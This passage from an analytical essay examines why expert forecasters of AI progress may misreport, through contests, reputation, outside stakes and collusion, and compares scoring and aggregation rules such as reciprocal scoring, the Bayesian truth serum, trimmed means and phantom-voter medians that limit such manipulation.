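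Sometimes an organiser wants to forecast a break in the trend. In the pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. A trend model with a constant pace of progress gives 0%, so averaging it equally with the experts' median would have cut their forecast from 20% to 10% without any evidence that 20% was too high.

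An organiser can build the possibility of a break into the trend model, for example by giving some probability to a doubling of the pace, but someone has to choose that probability. It is simpler to publish the panel's forecast and the trend forecast separately, and to ask panellists for their reasons whenever the two move far apart. This keeps real news visible in the panel's forecast, but the protection against manipulation is no longer automatic, because a person has to judge whether the reasons are good.

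## Reasons to misreport, alone and in a group

Anyone judging a panellist's reasons should also know what the panellist gains by giving a particular answer. These gains are easiest to work out for questions that resolve soon, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, because the organiser can reward accuracy within months. Even then, a forecaster who acts alone and does not care about the combined forecast can have good reasons to report something other than their belief.

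### Contests that pay only the winner

Many organisers give a prize or a title to the top scorer instead of paying forecasters in proportion to their scores, and a proper scoring rule then no longer guarantees honesty. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

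Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. Suppose three people think a benchmark score is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 100, and the closest forecast wins. If all three say 50, each has a one in three chance of winning. Someone who says 49 instead wins whenever the score is below 49.5, which is almost half the time.

Real contestants think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Landgraf separately modelled the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

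In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) worked out how far forecasters exaggerate in a very large contest. Suppose the evidence that everyone shares points to a benchmark score of 60, while one forecaster's private evidence points to 80 and is equally informative. The honest forecast is 70. But many rivals will be close to 60, so a forecaster who wins with a number near 60 has to share the prize with a crowd. It pays to move away from 60, even at some cost in accuracy. If private evidence is r times as informative as shared evidence, the weights on private evidence are

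honest weight = r / (1 + r)

contest weight = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

With r = 1 these are 0.5 and 0.62, so the contestant reports 72.4 instead of 70.

This exaggeration can improve a simple average. If the true score turns out to be 80 and the errors in private evidence cancel, a large honest panel averages 70, while a panel of contestants averages 72.4 because their exaggeration partly offsets the overcounting of shared evidence. Witkowski and colleagues cite an earlier proof that exaggeration can help in this way, but they point out that there are better combining rules than the simple average, and that these can use honest answers. An organiser who plans to extremize would rather have honest forecasts than guess how much people have already exaggerated.

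### A contest that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can make honesty strictly the best choice. Once the other entries are fixed, a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many sets of event outcomes for which a report could win. Many different reports must therefore win in the same cases, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer the honest one.

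Their solution is a lottery. Let each forecaster's score be 1 minus their Brier score. With n forecasters,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 100%, and each forecaster's own report affects their chance only through a proper score. In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%, so exaggerating now lowers their chance of winning.

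The drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins. In a field of n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 2% when n is 100. A second version runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins, but the number needed can be very large. In a field of 100, someone whose Brier score is better than everybody else's by 0.05 wins each lottery about 1.05% of the time instead of 1%. That person would need more than 200,000 questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a given rival.

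The second version also guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. AI benchmark questions don't meet this condition, because their results tend to move together.

### Staying close to the consensus

A forecaster who wants a reputation for being well informed may instead move towards what everybody already expects. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain why, using the case of a forecaster whom readers believe to be honest.

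Suppose a forecaster's honest answer is 70. Readers know that the shared evidence pointed to 60, so they can infer from a forecast of 70 that the forecaster's private evidence pointed to 80. But the forecaster expects the actual score to be around 70, which would make that private evidence look poor. The forecaster would look better if readers thought the private evidence had pointed to 70. An honest person with that evidence would report 65, so the forecaster reports 65.

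Readers who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. In the resulting equilibrium, forecasters can't convey everything they know. For example, they might be able to credibly report only whether their evidence was above or below the general expectation.

The argument assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Those who know they are unusually well informed may exaggerate instead, because good private evidence justifies larger departures from the consensus. The motive to shade also disappears if readers judge forecasters only by the size of their errors. Publishing each person's accuracy score should therefore help, but ranking people by those scores brings back the incentives of a contest.

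Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combined concern for reputation and the wish to win in one model. They found that the two motives can cancel out and leave forecasts honest, but only when they are exactly balanced.

### What professional economists do

Economic forecasters face both motives. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum studied 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 organisations gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters to gain the most from publicity, and industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, to care most about accuracy. Independent forecasters' predictions differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, and industrial companies' by 0.37.

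This is only indirect evidence of strategy, because independent forecasters might have used more unusual methods. It does fit the model Laster and colleagues proposed, in which forecasters with identical beliefs make different forecasts because each wants to be the only one who is right. A panel can then appear to disagree much more than it does.

Forecasters who wanted attention had little effect on the average because they went both above and below the consensus. In five of the six types of organisation, the differences averaged out to less than 0.1 points. Of 38 organisations with long records, only one was more accurate than the consensus over the whole period.

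Other evidence on who exaggerates is mixed. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, the data came from *Business Week* surveys between 1971 and 1992 and covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models. But *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports contradictory results from a different survey, which does not reveal who made which forecast, and suggests that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both results. Ottaviani and Sørensen read the 1997 results as showing that anonymous forecasters face similar incentives to named ones, so anonymity may not remove worries about reputation.

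Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies that found stock analysts exaggerated their earnings forecasts and one that suggested they herded in their buy and sell recommendations. In a laboratory experiment described by Newswise, forecasters misreported 51% of the time when the situation was more uncertain and 63% when it was less uncertain, apparently to protect their reputations. Misreporting for personal reasons therefore seems common, but an organiser can't safely assume its direction.

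### When a forecaster cares about the aggregate

An outside stake is a greater threat to the average, because everybody who shares it wants to move the aggregate in the same direction.

Suppose n experts forecast a probability and the organiser publishes the mean. Each expert's reward falls by S dollars per unit of squared error. One expert also gains V dollars per unit that the aggregate rises, where a full unit is the distance from 0 to 100%. If this expert reports d more than they believe, the aggregate rises by d/n and their expected Brier score worsens by d². Their expected profit from lying is

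profit = Vd/n − Sd²

A small enough lie is always profitable, because the first term then outweighs the second. The profit is largest at

best lie = V / (2nS)

With n = 300, S = $100 and V = $6,000, an expert does best by misreporting by 0.1, or ten percentage points. The lie gains the expert $2 and costs $1 in expected reward. A V of $6,000 is only $60 per percentage point, a small stake for someone whose shares or research funding depend on AI timelines.

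One such expert moves the aggregate by a thirtieth of a percentage point. But if all 300 have the same stake, they move it by the full ten points without coordinating. Opposing stakes would cancel to the extent that they were equally large and equally common.

In the formula, nS is the total the organiser puts at risk across the panel, here $30,000 for one question. Reducing the best lie from ten points to one would require raising that total to $300,000. LEAP pays an expert $2,000 for a year of surveys, so even $100 for a single question is probably generous.

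The formula leaves out conscience and the fear of being caught, which may well keep most experts honest when the profit is a dollar. It also assumes that the aggregate is a mean.

Agreement makes lying more attractive. If k experts have the same stake, each expert's lie benefits all k of them, so together they do best if each lies k times as far:

best lie in a group = kV / (2nS)

If V is only $600, an expert acting alone exaggerates by one point. Ten experts who agree to cooperate should each exaggerate by ten points.

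### Colluding against the organiser

Experts can also profit from collusion when they don't care about the aggregate. Suppose one expert believes an event has a 40% chance, another believes it has an 80% chance, and they agree to both report 60%. The table shows their combined Brier score.

| Reports | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
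| 60% and 60% | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Their combined score improves by 0.08 whatever the outcome. At $100 per unit of score, that guarantees them an extra $8 to divide between them. An organiser normally gets this improvement by averaging the experts' forecasts, but here the experts do the averaging themselves and the organiser pays them for it.

In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which an honest report has a higher expected payment than any other) has this weakness for yes-or-no events. Whenever the members of a group disagree, they can all report some single number that increases their total payment under both outcomes. That number isn't always the average of their beliefs. Under one alternative to the Brier score, two experts who believe 10% and 40% increase their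 total payment under both outcomes if they both report 27.5%, but not if they both report 25%.

With the Brier score, the profit from colluding grows with the square of the disagreement. Experts who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as experts who believe 40% and 60%. Chun and Shachter showed that paying experts relative to the rest of the panel also lets a group profit from colluding, unless the group includes the whole panel. The honest lottery described above uses relative scores, so colluders who share the prize can raise their combined chance of winning it.

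The experts don't need to know about the scheme. A website could collect honest forecasts, submit the average under every user's name, pay the users what their own forecasts would have earned, and keep the difference.

In the example with 40% and 80%, the organiser loses $8 but still gets the right mean. Collusion does more damage to other uses of the forecasts. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that identical reports hide both disagreement, which can make an organiser too confident, and differences in accuracy between experts. An organiser who weights experts by track record would then use the wrong weights.

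The colluders can also move the mean and still make a guaranteed profit. If both report the same probability, anywhere from about 55.3% to 63.2%, together they earn at least as much as they would by reporting honestly, whichever outcome occurs. For example, both could report 63%, which would raise their average by three points and still earn them more than honest reports would.

### A payment rule that removes the certain profit

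Freeman and colleagues found a strictly proper rule that prevents these profits as long as nobody reports a probability too close to 0% or 100%. But for five experts restricted to reports between 10% and 90%, the payments could run to tens of trillions of dollars. Scaling them down would leave experts in other situations with almost nothing at stake.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, then found rules that work for all probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, call the probability that an expert gave to the wrong outcome their miss. Someone who says 80% has a miss of 0.2 if the event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't, and their Brier score is the square of the miss. Leaving out a constant, one version of the rule is

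payment = (sum of the others' misses)² − (own miss)² + c × (sum of the others' misses)

where c can be any positive number. It works in four steps.

1. An expert acting alone controls only their own miss, which affects the payment exactly as an ordinary Brier score would. Honesty is therefore still the best individual choice.

2. Write U for the sum of everyone's misses and u for one expert's own miss. The first two terms of the payment are (U − u)² − u², which equals U² − 2Uu. The square of the individual miss has cancelled. When a group adds up its members' payments, the result depends only on the group's total miss and on what outsiders report, so members gain nothing by averaging their reports.

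3. If a group of k experts has a total miss of T and the outsiders have a total miss of R, the group receives (T + R)((k − 2)T + kR) + c((k − 1)T + kR). For any group of two or more, this rises as T rises.

4. If the group raises the sum of its reports, T falls if the event happens and rises if it doesn't. Lowering the sum does the reverse. Either way, the group gains under one outcome and loses under the other, so it can't make a certain profit.

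Suppose a third expert reports 60% and c is 0.1. The table shows what the two colluders receive together.

| Reports | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 1.12 | 2.40 |
| 60% and 60% | 1.12 | 2.40 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.94 | 2.66 |

Agreeing on 60% now gains them nothing. Agreeing on 70% is a gamble.

The rule would be hard to use on a large panel. With 300 experts, the sum of the others' misses can reach 299, and its square is about 89,000. At $100 per unit, one expert could be due almost $9 million, mostly because of other people's mistakes. Scaling the rule down to pay each expert at most roughly $100 would make an expert's own accuracy worth about a tenth of a cent. Experts also earn more when the others are wrong, which gives them a reason to withhold good evidence. That would be a serious drawback for a panel like LEAP, whose members share their reasoning.

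A group can still expect to profit. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, experts who all believe an event has a 50% chance agree to report 100%. With three experts and c = 0.1, each earns 0.85 by reporting honestly. The joint lie yields nothing if the event happens and 3.2 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.6. Under the ordinary Brier score, the same lie would double their expected penalty. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper rule could also prevent this kind of collusion.

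The rule also doesn't remove the motive to lie that comes from an outside stake. For an expert acting alone, the best lie is still to shift their report by V/(2nS), because their report affects their payment only through their own Brier score. For a group, the table's figures at $100 per unit show that the pair who move from 40% and 80% to 70% and 70% lose $18 if the event happens and gain $26 if it doesn't. Their lie raises the average of the three forecasts from 60% to 66.7%. If that rise is worth more than $18 to them, they come out ahead whatever happens. Any payment rule with a maximum loss has the same limit, because a group profits from lying if moving the aggregate is worth more to it than the maximum loss.

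## Rewarding honesty when the outcome is decades away

Every payment rule so far scores forecasts against an outcome, and a forecast about 2050 won't have one for over 20 years. At 5% interest, $100 paid in 2050, 24 years from now, is worth about $31 today, so the 25-cent penalty for exaggerating by five percentage points under the Brier score is worth only about 8 cents. In the extreme case, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world.

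The event may also be too vague to judge. LEAP's 2026 question compared AGI with a strong professional, but a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own article uses a stricter standard, a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Even if people in 2050 agree on every fact about a system, they could dispute whether it is AGI.

Researchers have proposed three scoring methods that let an organiser pay forecasters as soon as the survey closes. All three score a person's answers against other people's.

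### Predicting another group's forecast

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person for making forecasts close to the other group's median. The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and report honestly can best predict its median by estimating the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as the Schelling point, the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

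Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, modelled a forecaster who cares somewhat about the truth and somewhat about the prize. If a and b are the weights on the two, the forecaster's best report is

report = (a × best guess at the truth + b × expected average of the others) / (a + b)

In their model each forecaster has only their own independent evidence, so the two quantities are equal and everyone reports honestly. Shared evidence changes this. In the earlier example, where public reports point to 2042 and the true year is 2030, an honest panel averages 2036. But each expert expects the others' estimates to be closer to 2042 than their own, so the prize encourages everyone to report a year closer to 2042. They also expect the others to do this, which moves their reports closer still. The average settles at 2038 if a and b are equal, and at 2042 if people care only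 about the prize, in which case their private evidence has no effect. Karger and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result from 2014, in which paying two people to agree reveals only what both of them know.

Their remedy is to use large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use that evidence. This works for an obscure article, but less well for knowledge of an unreleased AI system. If each person's chance is only 1%, the whole team misses the evidence 61% of the time.

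Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities that would be known by the end of the month, such as Covid cases and oil prices. Everyone could win one of five $100 prizes, but the rule for winning varied at random. The table shows each group's median accuracy, measured in standard deviations better than the average person in the random-draw group.

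| How people won a prize | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.34 |
| Closest to the outcomes | 0.53 |
| Closest to a panel of superforecasters | 0.52 |

People forecast as well when they were rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' answers as when they were rewarded for predicting the outcomes, though they did slightly worse on a second measure that used their full range of percentiles. The 17 superforecasters were themselves competing for a prize based on the outcomes, so the experiment shows that people forecast well when they predict an honest panel. It did not test whether two panels stay honest when they are only predicting each other.

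In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used two panels of that kind, with about a dozen excellent forecasters each, to estimate how many US Covid deaths 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Some of these rankings fit later research, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters also thought a three-week stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy, and later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

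The forecasters were also too optimistic about the pandemic itself. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

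### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people for reporting evidence that helps predict what somebody else will report.

1. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely beforehand, and each expert has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three.

2. An expert whose evidence points to fast progress therefore gives a 5/9 chance that a colleague's evidence does too. An expert whose evidence points to slow progress gives 4/9.

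3. The organiser asks only "fast or slow?", converts the answer into 5/9 or 4/9, and uses the Brier score to compare that number with one colleague's answer.

Suppose the organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the score. If the colleague is honest, an expert can expect to earn $75.31 by being honest and $74.07 by being dishonest.

But if everyone says "fast" regardless of their evidence, they each get $80.25. Nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer, so this is also an equilibrium. It pays better than honesty, even though the answers contain no information. In a 2014 online experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, participants in a repeated game with peer prediction payments learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most participants without such payments told the truth.

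To calculate the 5/9 and 4/9, the organiser must also know the prior and the reliability of the evidence, which nobody knows for AGI.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k scores

score = ln(xₖ / yₖ) + c × Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

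Here xₖ is the share of the panel that chose k, yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, pⱼ is this person's prediction of the share choosing answer j, and the sum covers all possible answers. The first term rewards choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted, the same comparison the surprisingly popular method uses to pick a winner. The second term penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero if they are perfect. The organiser can set c to any positive number.

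Suppose 40% of a panel say that AI will pass a milestone by 2035, but everyone had predicted that 30% of the panel would say so. People who said yes get a bonus of ln(40/30) = 0.29, and people who said no get ln(60/70) = −0.15. If c is 1, everyone also loses 0.02 because their predictions of the panel's answers were off.

Honesty raises a panellist's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes the answer is yes will tend to think that yes is more common than the rest of the panel realises, and so expects a bonus for answering yes. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if the panel is large and its members start from the same prior.

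Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, with donations to charity as the reward. With this incentive, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the control group. This is encouraging, but surveying people who accept the organiser's word that honesty is rewarded is an easier test of the method than surveying experts who have studied the formula and want to manipulate the result.

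### When a group agrees on a number

The main objection to all three methods is that the organiser pays for agreement, and people can agree on something false. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and each of these outcomes is an equilibrium.

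If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same number, 500 million is the only answer left. This is a good reason to include people known for diligence. But a reputation for stubbornness influences the others just as much. If everybody knows that Anna will say 100 million whatever the evidence, Bob and Charlie should say 100 million too.

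Organisers have three possible defences.

Karger and colleagues recommend hiding who is on which team and using more than two teams. This makes it harder for friends to arrange their answers, although AI experts often know each other. These measures don't help when everyone can see the same public forecast. Two teams that have never met can both look up the latest Metaculus date, expect the other team to do the same, and give nearly identical answers.

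Whether lying pays also depends on how many forecasters collude. If 10% of each team say 2060 while the honest members say 2040, the medians stay near 2040 and the liars lose money. If 60% say 2060, both medians become 2060, the liars get the full prize and the honest members lose money. An ordinary score would penalize even a majority for a false forecast once the outcome was known.

Under the Bayesian truth serum, a panel earns nothing if all its members give the same answer and all predict this, so unanimity is no longer profitable in itself. But some members can still profit by coordinating to make an answer more common than the panel predicted. Suppose only 30 of 100 people believe that AI will pass the milestone by 2035, and everyone predicts that 30% will say yes. If ten of the others agree to say yes too, the organiser sees 40%, as in the honest example, and the ten collect the bonus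 of 0.29. This works only if the rest of the panel doesn't expect it.

**Mixing in questions that resolve.** *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using these methods to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. Questions that resolve soon reward careful work and identify people who forecast well. They don't give forecasters a reason to answer the long-range questions honestly, because anyone can see that a question about 2050 won't resolve next year. Even sincere forecasters may behave differently on the two kinds of question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that XPT participants who were especially worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried other participants were, which is a problem for any method that pays people to predict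 each other.

Of these defences, I would rely most on including some panellists whom everyone expects to be honest, but an organiser can't verify that expectation for a forecast about 2050.

### Letting a judge decide

An organiser who is willing to wait can deal with vagueness by naming a judge, as the XPT did when it asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The domain experts' forecast of 9% for 2030 came from only five people.

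The question is easy to resolve, but it is about Bostrom's statements as well as about AI. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives by some date, t the chance that the judge affirms it if it has arrived, and f the chance that the judge affirms it if it hasn't. Then

probability of a yes = pt + (1 − p)f

Someone who thinks AGI is 10% likely, and that the judge will be wrong one time in ten either way, should answer 18%, which is the 9% chance that the judge correctly reports AGI plus the 9% chance that the judge wrongly reports it. When an event is unlikely, even a fairly reliable judge can make the correct answer much higher than the forecaster's real belief.

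The superforecasters' answers do show a gap in this direction. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability for AGI by 2070 was 13%, lower than the 20.5% they had given for Bostrom affirming it by 2050. Doubts about Bostrom's judgement are only one possible reason. The later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and Bostrom might accept less. It also did not reward accuracy, and more people answered it. Some forecasters did treat convincing the judge as a separate obstacle. One team mentioned unknown barriers to "AGI creation or Nick Bostrom Convincing".

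For LEAP's AGI question, the panel itself decides by majority vote whether AGI exists. A majority depends less on one person's opinions and health. But FRI planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2050. The voters would also be judging their own forecasts, and those who predicted a late date would have a reason to keep voting no. A small group could decide a close vote. If 135 of 300 panellists honestly thought AGI existed, another 16 could produce a majority by agreeing to say so.

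### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

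Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure.

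The judge formula shows when the two coincide. Here t is the share of the panel that would vote for a scenario if it had happened, and f is the share that would vote for it if it hadn't. A panellist should expect an average share of pt + (1 − p)f, which equals p if the whole panel always votes correctly. But under LEAP's squared-error scoring, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should answer 17%. If the penalty were proportional to the size of the error, the best answer would be 10%. Someone who is sure that progress won't be rapid, but expects 23% of the panel to say it was, would answer 23%.

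A LEAP report co-author replied to Bouchard, defending the design as a way to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. FRI nonetheless corrected the report by early December 2025, and it now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Correcting the description did not resolve any confusion among respondents, and at least one superforecaster said they had misread the question.

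Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, because in that scenario AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The LEAP author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed to add the words "best matching", which the report had left out.

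The AGI question from 2026 avoids confusing votes with probabilities because panellists directly give the probability of a majority. But a panellist who answers 80% could be unsure about AI or about the future voters. To find out which, an organiser could also ask for the panellist's own probability that AGI will exist, without scoring that answer. A large gap between the two answers would show that much of the forecast is about the voters.

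## How far a coordinated minority can move an aggregate

No payment rule deters a group that gains more from moving the aggregate than it can lose in rewards. An organiser who expects such a group can instead choose a combining rule that limits how far a minority can move the aggregate, whatever its members want.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the share of false reports at which a group can push the aggregate to any value it wants. For dates, the mean has a breakdown point near zero. If one panellist in 300 says 5040 instead of 2040, the mean moves by ten years, and an even later date would move it further.

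A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the answers at each end and averages the rest. Dropping the top and bottom 25% gives a breakdown point of 25%, because if a larger group coordinates, some of its answers will survive the trimming. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. No sensible rule that treats everyone alike can do better, because once half the panel is lying, nobody can tell from the answers which half.

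Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so the mean is less fragile for probabilities than for dates. A group that makes up 10% of a panel can move a mean probability by at most ten percentage points. Even for dates, the breakdown point doesn't measure how far a group smaller than that threshold can move the aggregate.

### What 10% of a panel can do

Suppose the honest members of a panel give an average probability of 30%, and a group that makes up 10% of the panel reports 100%. The mean becomes

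0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 100% = 37%

The median depends only on the order of the answers. The group's answers are all at the top, so the lower half of the panel consists entirely of honest people. If the group's share of the panel is a, the median moves to this percentile of the honest answers:

0.5 / (1 − a)

For a = 10%, this is the 56th percentile. For a = 25%, it is the 67th, while the mean rises to 47.5%.

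The gap between the 50th and 56th percentiles depends on how much the honest members disagree. The table compares three large panels, each with an average honest forecast of 30%. Honest forecasts are spread evenly from 20% to 40% on the narrow panel and from 0% to 60% on the wide one. On the split panel, three-fifths of the honest members forecast 10% and the rest forecast 60%.

| Honest panel | Rule | No attackers | 10% attackers | 25% attackers |
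|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Mean | 30% | 37% | 47.5% |
| Narrow | Median | 30% | 31% | 33% |
| Wide | Median | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| Split | Median | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Split | Mean after dropping 25% at each end | 25% | 31% | 40% |

(On the narrow and wide panels, the trimmed mean gives the same results as the median.)

On the split panel, the median doesn't move until attackers make up about 17% of it, when it jumps by 50 points. If the two camps were 52% and 48% of the honest forecasters, attackers would need to be only 4% of the panel. This is a realistic concern for AI timelines because the 2023 ESPAI answers about occupations formed two such clusters. If the honest forecasters answered as the combined ESPAI respondents did for 2048, attackers making up a third of the panel could raise the median from 20% to 60%, the honest forecasters' 75th percentile.

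The formula compares the result with the honest members' forecast alone. A group does more damage if its members would otherwise have given low answers, because their switch removes low answers as well as adding high ones. If the lowest 10% of the wide panel switched to 100%, the median would rise to 36% instead of 33%.

### Rules that make exaggeration pointless

The mean also gives panellists who only want the aggregate to be right a reason to exaggerate. A panellist who believes 50% but expects the mean to be 30% can pull it closer to 50% by reporting 100%. This doesn't work with the median. If the median is below 50%, an honest answer of 50% is already above it, so a higher answer would change nothing and an answer below the median could only lower it.

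A rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the aggregate closer to the number they favour by reporting a different one. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified every such rule that treats all participants alike. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the formula. The organiser adds n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantom voters, to the n real answers and takes the median of them all:

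aggregate = median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, …, αₙ)

If the organiser wants the aggregate to equal the forecast whenever all the experts agree, the lowest phantom must be 0% and the highest 100%. These two cancel out, which leaves n − 1 phantoms to choose. Suppose three experts say 10%, 20% and 90%. With the two remaining phantoms at 0% and 100%, the result is the ordinary median, 20%. With them at 33% and 67%, the result is 33%, the middle of the five numbers.

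Evenly spaced phantoms prevent sudden jumps. On the split panel, they would give 40% with no attackers, 46% with 10% and 55% with 25%. A group that makes up a fraction *a* of the panel can never move this rule's result by more than *a*. The disadvantage is that the rule pulls results towards 50%. On the wide panel, it gives 37.5% even when everyone is honest.

Laraki and Varloot extended Moulin's result to whole probability distributions, such as timelines for an event. For each year, the organiser applies the formula to the experts' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. No expert can then bring the aggregate probability for any year closer to their own by misreporting. The method needs no payments, so it suits forecasts whose outcomes are decades away.

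The choice of phantoms matters here too. If three experts are certain that AGI will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2060, the ordinary median gives 2040 a probability of 100%. Evenly spaced phantoms give each year a probability of one third, and Laraki and Varloot proved that this is the only rule with their strategyproof property that always represents such experts equally.

They also proved that some reasonable-sounding requirements are incompatible with this property:

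- An organiser might want every date that any expert considers possible to remain possible in the aggregate. No strategyproof rule that respects unanimity can guarantee this when the dates form a continuous range.
- An organiser might want the aggregate probability of any event, such as arrival between 2035 and 2040, to depend only on the probabilities that experts give to that event. The only strategyproof rule that does this is a dictatorship, which always copies the same expert.
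- People can also judge closeness by comparing the probabilities of separate outcomes, instead of the probabilities of arrival by each year. With four or more outcomes, only a dictatorship is strategyproof for both kinds of people, if the rule must also keep anything that all experts consider certain.

The main limit of strategyproof rules is that people do best by reporting the result they want, which Laraki and Varloot call their "preferred output", even if they don't believe it. Someone who wants the aggregate to match their belief will forecast honestly, but someone who believes 2040 and wants the aggregate to be 2060 does best to report 2060. The rule only removes any reason to exaggerate further, for example by reporting 2300. Laraki and Varloot mention conflicts of interest on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration, but under a strategyproof rule an adviser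 with a stake in a drug could still report the verdict that suits them.

### The best rule against experts who lie

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, looked for the aggregation rule that does best against the most damaging lies. In their model, n experts answer a yes-or-no question, and k of them are attackers who know the right answer, see everyone else's reports and coordinate. The honest experts have equally reliable evidence, which can overlap in any way, and they report what it suggests. The organiser again tries to minimise regret, which here means the worst-case shortfall against somebody who sees only the honest answers and knows how to combine them.

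If the organiser cares about the absolute size of the error, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest answers. With x answers of yes,

forecast = (x − k) / (n − 2k)

The forecast is 0% if x is k or less and 100% if x is n − k or more. With 100 experts, ten attackers and 60 yes answers, the forecast is 50/80, or 62.5%.

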